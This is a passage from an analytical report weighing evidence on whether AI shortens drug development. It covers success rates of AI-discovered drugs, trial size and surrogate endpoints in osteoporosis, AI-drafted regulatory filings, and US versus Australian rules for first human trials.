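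Verge Genomics came closer to what Teslo and Scannell recommend by choosing its drug target from patterns of gene activity in nervous tissue from people with ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the resulting drug, VRG50635, didn't get beyond an early-stage trial. Tissue from patients who have died may show the final stage of the disease but not its cause. Teslo asks for a different kind of human data, measurements of a drug's effects in living people.

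All three drugs fit Teslo's diagnosis, because they seemed tolerable enough to test in patients but then didn't help them. Exscientia's DSP-1181, which the company presented in 2020 as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, failed earlier and went no further than Phase I.

### Pooled success rates

Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group made the best-known count in 2024. They found that 24 AI-discovered drugs had completed Phase I by the end of 2023, and 21 of them (88 percent) had succeeded. Only ten had completed Phase II, and four of those succeeded. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) compares the Phase I rate with a historical range of 40 to 65 percent and describes the Phase II rate as ordinary. Bilodeau similarly said in July 2026 that AI drugs have tended to do better in Phase I, but that the advantage might not last.

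The Phase I advantage is probably real but smaller than it looks. If the normal success rate is 50 percent, 21 successes out of 24 would almost never happen by chance. If it is the FDA's figure of 70 percent, a result at least that good would happen by chance about 4 percent of the time. AI companies may also choose easier cases. Rachel DeVay Jacobson, chief scientific officer of Powerhouse Biology, points out in Scientific Computing World's *Why the AI drug revolution hasn’t delivered* that most of their drugs act on established targets, where earlier drugs have already revealed many of the dangers. A repurposed drug such as baricitinib is easier still, because it has already passed safety tests. "Success" in Phase I largely means that the company decided to continue, which a start-up with one main drug has a strong incentive to do.

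There are too few Phase II results to show whether AI has improved efficacy. Four successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. Jacobson says there are too few cases for a statistical analysis, though she suspects that current methods won't improve efficacy much.

If the pooled rates are right, the chance of approval for a drug entering trials would rise from 5–10 percent to 9–18 percent, according to a consulting group's estimate that Santoro relays. He adds that the whole gain comes from the cheapest phase. With the second set of pass rates given earlier in this report, raising the Phase I rate from 50 to 85 percent would cut the number of drugs that must enter trials for each approval from 8.7 to 5.1. Developers would still need 4.3 Phase II trials and 1.7 Phase III trials per approval. They would save the preclinical work and Phase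 I trials of between three and four drugs. At $11.8 million for preclinical work, the figure Hershberg cites, and Santoro's $4 million for a Phase I trial, that comes to about $56 million per approved drug. The saving is useful, but it is only about a tenth of the spending that the earlier calculation from Hershberg's figures implied.

A real improvement in Phase II would be worth far more. If the Phase II success rate rose from 40 to 60 percent, developers would need a third fewer drugs for each approval at every step up to and including Phase II.

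### How much time companies report saving

AI companies usually advertise speed. Their figures cover different stretches of the work:

| Programme | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib (Insilico) | Finding the target to choosing a preclinical candidate | About 18 months |
| Rentosertib (Insilico) | Finding the target to Phase I | About 30 months |
| 22 Insilico programmes | Discovery to the safety studies needed for an IND | 12–18 months on average |
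| REC-1245 (Recursion) | Discovery to the safety studies needed for an IND | 18 months |
| Zasocitinib (Nimbus) | Start of work on the target to identifying the compound | 4–9 years |

The range for zasocitinib reflects a disagreement over when the work began. Schrödinger dates the choice of target to 2011, and IntuitionLabs dates the start of the programme to around 2016. Either way, zasocitinib, which has by far the best clinical results, took at least as long to discover as a conventional drug.

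*TechBio 3.0* compares Insilico's 18 months with a usual three to five years, and Santoro's article compares it with four to six. The reported figures don't agree well even for the same drug. Santoro gives Insilico's cost for this step as roughly $2.6 million, while *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* gives about $150,000 and advises caution because the numbers come from the industry.

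Some of Insilico's speed may come from fast, cheap contract laboratories rather than from AI. The company does much of its laboratory work in China, where start-ups reportedly reach human trials much sooner than in the US. A fair test would compare companies that use the same laboratories, some with AI and some without, but none of these figures comes from such a comparison.

Even if the claims of faster discovery are taken at face value, human trials take up most of the development time. Insilico took about 30 months to get from a target to the first Phase I trial of rentosertib, which began in early 2022. If the Phase III results arrive on schedule in October 2029, the human trials will have taken more than seven and a half years, including the gaps between them. The chemist Peter Coveney of University College London thinks AI might shorten development from ten years to nine in some cases.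 Kazimi says discovery typically takes the first four years of a decade or longer, so cutting it to 18 months would save two and a half years. People with pulmonary fibrosis may live only a few years after diagnosis, so that saving could determine whether the drug arrives in time for them.

### What would count against Teslo's view

So far the record fits her prediction fairly well, with zasocitinib as a partial exception, but these drugs came from older methods. Recursion's founders published the screen behind REC-994 in 2015, and Nimbus and Insilico had their compounds by about 2021. Clinical results have hardly begun to arrive from the antibody design tools that improved so quickly in 2025, or from the AI agents that now do much of the work in some research fields. A drug designed with them today may not finish Phase III until the mid-2030s, so the slow trials Teslo complains about also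 delay any test of her view against these newer tools.

The clearest evidence against Teslo's assessment would be a Phase II success rate well above 40 percent for AI-discovered drugs with new targets. Researchers would need about 50 completed Phase II trials, five times as many as Jayatunga and colleagues had, to tell a true rate of 60 percent from 40 percent with reasonable confidence. They would also have to list the drugs before the results came in, so that companies couldn't drop the AI label from failures or add it to successes.

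Two large sets of results should arrive before then. Generate Biomedicines is testing an asthma antibody, GB-0895, in two Phase III trials of 786 people each, with main results expected in late 2028 or early 2029. The company used AI to make the antibody bind tightly and last long enough for one injection every six months. It targets TSLP, as does an asthma drug already on the market, so success would again mean a better molecule for a known target. Rentosertib's results, due later in 2029, matter more for Teslo's argument. If the drug clearly slows the disease, software will have helped find a target that works in patients, the step she considers hardest for AI. One success wouldn't show how often that happens, and neither would one failure, since about 40 percent of drugs fail in Phase III anyway.

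## Evidence on the length and cost of trials

Teslo argues that Amodei confused a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trials in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. In the podcast's transcript, Amodei makes a milder claim than the one she criticises. Patel remarked that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, and Amodei replied that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast." Patel then assumed, for the sake of argument, that they would take a year. Later, Amodei worried that AI would discover drugs faster than the approval process could handle them, so that "the pipeline will get jammed up." He suggested that regulators might ask for less when a drug is clearly safe and effective. He and Teslo both want reform, and they differ mainly on how much a better drug would shorten its own trials.

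Teslo points out that recruiting 1,000 patients at ten hospitals takes time however promising the drug is. She argues that AI models would need far more data from learning trials before they could make drugs almost certain to work. Even then, trials wouldn't become a formality, because a validation trial would have to show a benefit to patients, which takes years in diseases that progress slowly. Researchers sometimes stop a trial early because the drug works overwhelmingly well, but she doesn't think this can be a general solution.

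### Osteoporosis and surrogate endpoints

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers can imitate it well by removing a rat's ovaries, which makes the rat lose bone much as these women do. The rat's response to a drug predicts theirs. Osteoporosis drugs succeed in Phase III 83.7 percent of the time, compared with 57.8 percent for all drugs. Yet Teslo counts only two candidates left in late-stage development.

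Teslo attributes the length and cost of these trials to their endpoint, fractures. Fractures are fairly rare even among people at high risk, so a Phase III trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Even at a success rate of 83.7 percent, a company would spend about $600 million to $1.2 billion on Phase III for each drug that passed.

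The example shows that a high success rate isn't enough to attract investment, but Teslo may overstate how much the rat contributes to that rate and how much the trials deter investors. Companies also measure bone density in Phase II, so they have good evidence from people before they pay for Phase III. And doctors can already prescribe cheap generic drugs for osteoporosis, so a new one would be hard to sell even if trials were cheap, which is Scannell's "better than the Beatles" problem.

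Teslo also cites *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), in which Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found that blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment than solid tumours. About 92 percent of FDA approvals for blood cancers relied on surrogate endpoints, compared with about half for solid tumours. A company usually files its patents before trials begin, so a shorter trial leaves more years to sell the drug without competition. The study estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner would raise research investment by 7 to 23 percent.

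Even at the top of that range, treatments for blood cancers would have to reach the market three to four years sooner to explain the whole gap. Other differences probably contribute. Doctors can often monitor a blood cancer with blood samples, for example, which makes it easier to study. Still, the finding supports Teslo's warning that if AI improves drugs but trials stay slow, money will go to diseases with quick endpoints rather than to slow ones such as ageing.

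Bone density is the obvious surrogate for osteoporosis. Teslo describes the effort to qualify it in a January 2026 report for the Institute for Progress. According to the report's title, validating the endpoint took 12 years. She thinks AI could help find other surrogates by searching the data of many trials at once. But she says bone density was held up for reasons other than science: different companies held the trial data, nobody had much reason to pay for work that would benefit every competitor, and the regulatory process was long and opaque. Her explanation would be weaker if companies can now rely on bone density and still avoid osteoporosis.

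Surrogates can also mislead. In 1990, Lawrence Riggs's group at the Mayo Clinic reported that sodium fluoride raised spinal bone density by about a third but did not significantly reduce spinal fractures, and patients taking it had more fractures elsewhere. Researchers therefore have to check a surrogate against fractures across many trials, which is part of why the process is slow.

### How much a better drug can shrink a trial

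Teslo's distinction leaves out a third quantity, the size of a drug's benefit. A trial needs fewer patients when the drug works better, but not when researchers are simply more confident that it works. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much the size of the benefit matters.

Suppose a company tests an osteoporosis drug in two groups of equal size. It wants a 90 percent chance of detecting a real benefit, and it accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in either direction. The standard formula for the number of fractures the trial must record is

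fractures needed = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, the fracture rate on the drug divided by the rate in the control group. The numbers 1.96 and 1.28 come from the 5 percent and 90 percent requirements. If 2 percent of untreated people have a fracture each year, a three-year trial needs roughly these numbers:

| What the trial compares | Hazard ratio | Fractures needed | People needed |
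|---|---|---|---|
| A drug that cuts fractures by 30%, against placebo | 0.70 | 330 | 6,500 |
| A drug that halves fractures, against placebo | 0.50 | 88 | 2,000 |
| A drug that halves fractures, against an older drug that cuts them by 30% | 0.71 | 371 | 10,300 |

A trial of a drug that halves fractures needs less than a third as many people as a trial of one that cuts them by 30 percent. If the company still enrolled 6,500 people, it would record 88 fractures after about 11 months instead of three years. Better drugs can therefore make trials smaller and faster, and a one-year trial is statistically possible.

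The last row of the table shows why this may not happen in practice. When patients already have a decent treatment, it is often unethical to give the control group a placebo. The new drug then has to beat the old one, which takes a larger trial than testing the weaker drug against placebo did. As medicine improves, each new drug has to be much better than the last to keep trials the same size.

The need to check safety also limits how small and short trials can be. About 3,000 people have to take a drug for researchers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000. In a trial of 2,000 people split evenly between the drug and a control, only 1,000 take it. Some harms also appear late. Bisphosphonates, the standard osteoporosis drugs, can cause unusual fractures of the thigh bone, mostly after several years of use. Better drug design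 might make such harms rarer, but researchers would still have to look for them.

Trials that use surrogates have the same limit. If a drug raised bone density by half a standard deviation (a measure of how much patients differ), a trial of about 170 people could detect the effect. But no regulator would judge the safety of a drug for millions of older women based on so few people.

This limit matters for real drugs, such as zasocitinib. By the same kind of calculation, about ten patients per group would have been enough to show that zasocitinib clears skin better than placebo, but Takeda enrolled 1,801 people in its first two Phase III trials. Making the drug more effective would hardly have made those trials smaller.

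### What AI speeds up in running trials

AI can also save time on the documents a trial requires. Weave sells AutoIND, a tool that uses a language model to draft parts of an IND. Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, tested it on two applications that Takeda had written by hand and the FDA had already cleared. For each application, the tool drafted the summaries of the laboratory and animal studies from about 60 study reports, which totaled 18,870 pages in one case and 11,425 in the other.

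The drafts took 3.7 and 2.6 hours. Takeda's experienced writers estimated that a first draft takes about 100 hours by hand, so the tool saved around 97 percent of the time. However, the researchers didn't time any manual writing or measure how long an expert would need to correct the AI's drafts.

The drafts would need substantial correction. An experienced regulatory writer scored the two sets at 69.6 and 77.9 percent. The drafts scored above 89 percent for factual correctness, but they were three to five times as long as an expert's and gave too little prominence to the most important results. Eser and colleagues say they found no critical regulatory errors. This is hard to reconcile with their own examples of critical errors, which include leaving out a required analysis of the doses prepared for animals, because every draft left it out. Takeda and Weave also paid for the study. However,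 the tool ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, and current models would probably do much better.

Even a perfect draft would save little time overall, since 100 hours is only two and a half weeks of work for one person. Novo Nordisk saves more, almost 12 weeks, by writing trial reports faster. If that whole saving brought a drug to market earlier, it would be worth about $1.3 billion in sales, based on the company's figure of $15 million a day. But the daily figure applies only to very successful drugs, and people still have to check the report before it goes to a regulator.

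Large companies can train such tools on their own archives, which small ones don't have. Teslo proposes buying the regulatory files of bankrupt companies to close that gap. The FDA keeps most filings confidential, even for drugs abandoned long ago. When researchers asked for the file on an HIV drug abandoned more than 20 years earlier, the agency released 464 pages but removed everything about manufacturing. Teslo's plan avoids this problem because a US bankruptcy court can sell a failed company's files without involving the FDA.

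She estimates that the fund would cost $2.5 million and buy 100 files, 20 for each of five kinds of drug, such as antibodies and gene therapies. She bases the price on one bankruptcy in which two files sold for $25,000 each. She also cites a study of 766 drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000 to show that experience with regulators matters. In that study, familiarity with the process explained 30 to 55 percent of large firms' advantage in approval times.

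The plan is cheap enough to be worth trying, but a model trained on old filings could learn to include unnecessary data. Companies often send the FDA more data than it requires because they copy whatever it accepted before, and a tool that imitated those filings would produce the same excess faster. The files also include letters between companies and the FDA, which may be more useful than the applications because they show what reviewers asked for.

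### Starting the first human trial

Teslo wants the US to adopt something like Australia's Clinical Trial Notification system for most first trials in people. In Australia, an ethics committee with scientific expertise reviews the trial, and the company then notifies the national regulator without waiting for its approval. The regulator can still inspect or stop a trial. In the US, the FDA and an ethics board both review a trial before it starts. Teslo says this double review slows learning. She also says Australian hospitals can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast, based on informal interviews with people in the industry.

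*Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026) gives a more detailed comparison. The Institute for Progress lists this September report under Adam Kroetsch, a former FDA employee. The institute also publishes Teslo's reports, so the report isn't an entirely independent check on her view.

| | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Time from choosing a candidate to the first dose | 26.5 months | 19 months |
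| Role of the regulator | Has 30 days to review the IND | Receives a notification |
| Ethics review | Usually starts after the FDA has finished | Runs alongside the scientific review |
| Contracts with hospitals | Each hospital negotiates its own | All hospitals use a standard agreement |
| Cost of a Phase I trial | $1.4–6.6 million | $1.2–2.5 million |

By these figures, Australia is 28 percent faster, not twice as fast, though Teslo may have meant a shorter part of the process. The institute's times vary with the type of drug, and they come largely from interviews because companies and the FDA publish little about what happens before a trial.

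The report attributes most of the difference to manufacturing requirements. Before a first trial, US companies often prove that their laboratory tests of the drug meet nearly commercial standards and collect months of data on its stability in storage. Developing and validating one new potency test for a cell therapy can take six months to a year. The FDA doesn't formally require all of this, but companies do it because the rules are vague and they fear the agency will block the trial. Australia exempts Phase I trials from the manufacturing standards for commercial drugs, and the institute estimates that Australia's lighter requirements save six to nine months.

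Critics of US policy make a similar point. Harding (2026), who works at the biotech investor Atlas Venture, says in *Make US INDs Great Again* that the FDA's 30-day review is faster than China's, about as fast as Australia's, and not a significant bottleneck. He blames the amount of data the FDA expects and the delays after it clears a trial. Companies could once treat the first volunteer within days of clearance, but now they need at least one or two months and often more than six, because ethics boards are slow and hospitals negotiate their contracts one by one. Preparation takes even longer. Nguyen says in *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?* that, on average, more than a year passes between a company's preliminary meeting with the FDA and its final submission.

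Karim Mikhail, an FDA official, agrees in the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that unclear requirements lead companies to submit too much. Harding adds that reviewers apply the requirements inconsistently and that companies are therefore right to be cautious.

Teslo's emphasis on double review therefore seems partly misplaced. The FDA's review does cause delays beyond its 30 days, because ethics boards usually wait for it and companies gather extra data to be sure of passing. But if the US abolished that review and companies kept preparing the same manufacturing data, most of the gap with Australia would remain. A notification system would save much more if the US also relaxed its manufacturing requirements for small trials, as the institute recommends.

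AI tools like AutoIND wouldn't help much here either. The Institute for Progress says that writing an IND takes only a few weeks once the data exist. Software can't speed up a stability test, though it might help a company work out which tests it can safely skip.

Starting 7.5 months earlier would shorten a ten-year development by only about 6 percent, but that time can matter a lot to a small company. The institute puts a typical biotech company's spending at about $2 million a month, so the delay costs around $15 million, more than twice the price of even an expensive US Phase I trial. Some of that money would go to other projects anyway. Delays also add up when researchers have to redesign a drug after seeing how it behaves in people, as they did with CAR-T. If a project needed three first trials in a row, starting each one 7.5 months earlier would save almost two years.

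Researchers also learn more slowly when they can't easily change a trial already running. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development found that it takes an average of 260 days from noticing that a trial's plan needs a change to getting the last approval for it. In Australia, companies usually need only the ethics committee's approval for a change.

The institute says Australia has run more than 18,000 trials since 2006 with no evidence that they are less safe. However, serious harm is so rare in early trials that a modest difference would be hard to detect. Harding adds that review quality may vary more across many committees, and that some reviewers may have less experience than the FDA's.

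The FDA (2026) took applications from 15 September to 30 October for a pilot that borrows from the Australian model. Its acting commissioner has reported significant interest, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*. Outside research institutions will help companies prepare their INDs, and the FDA will review the parts as they arrive. The FDA will still decide whether each trial may start, so Harding fears that the pilot will only add another layer of review.
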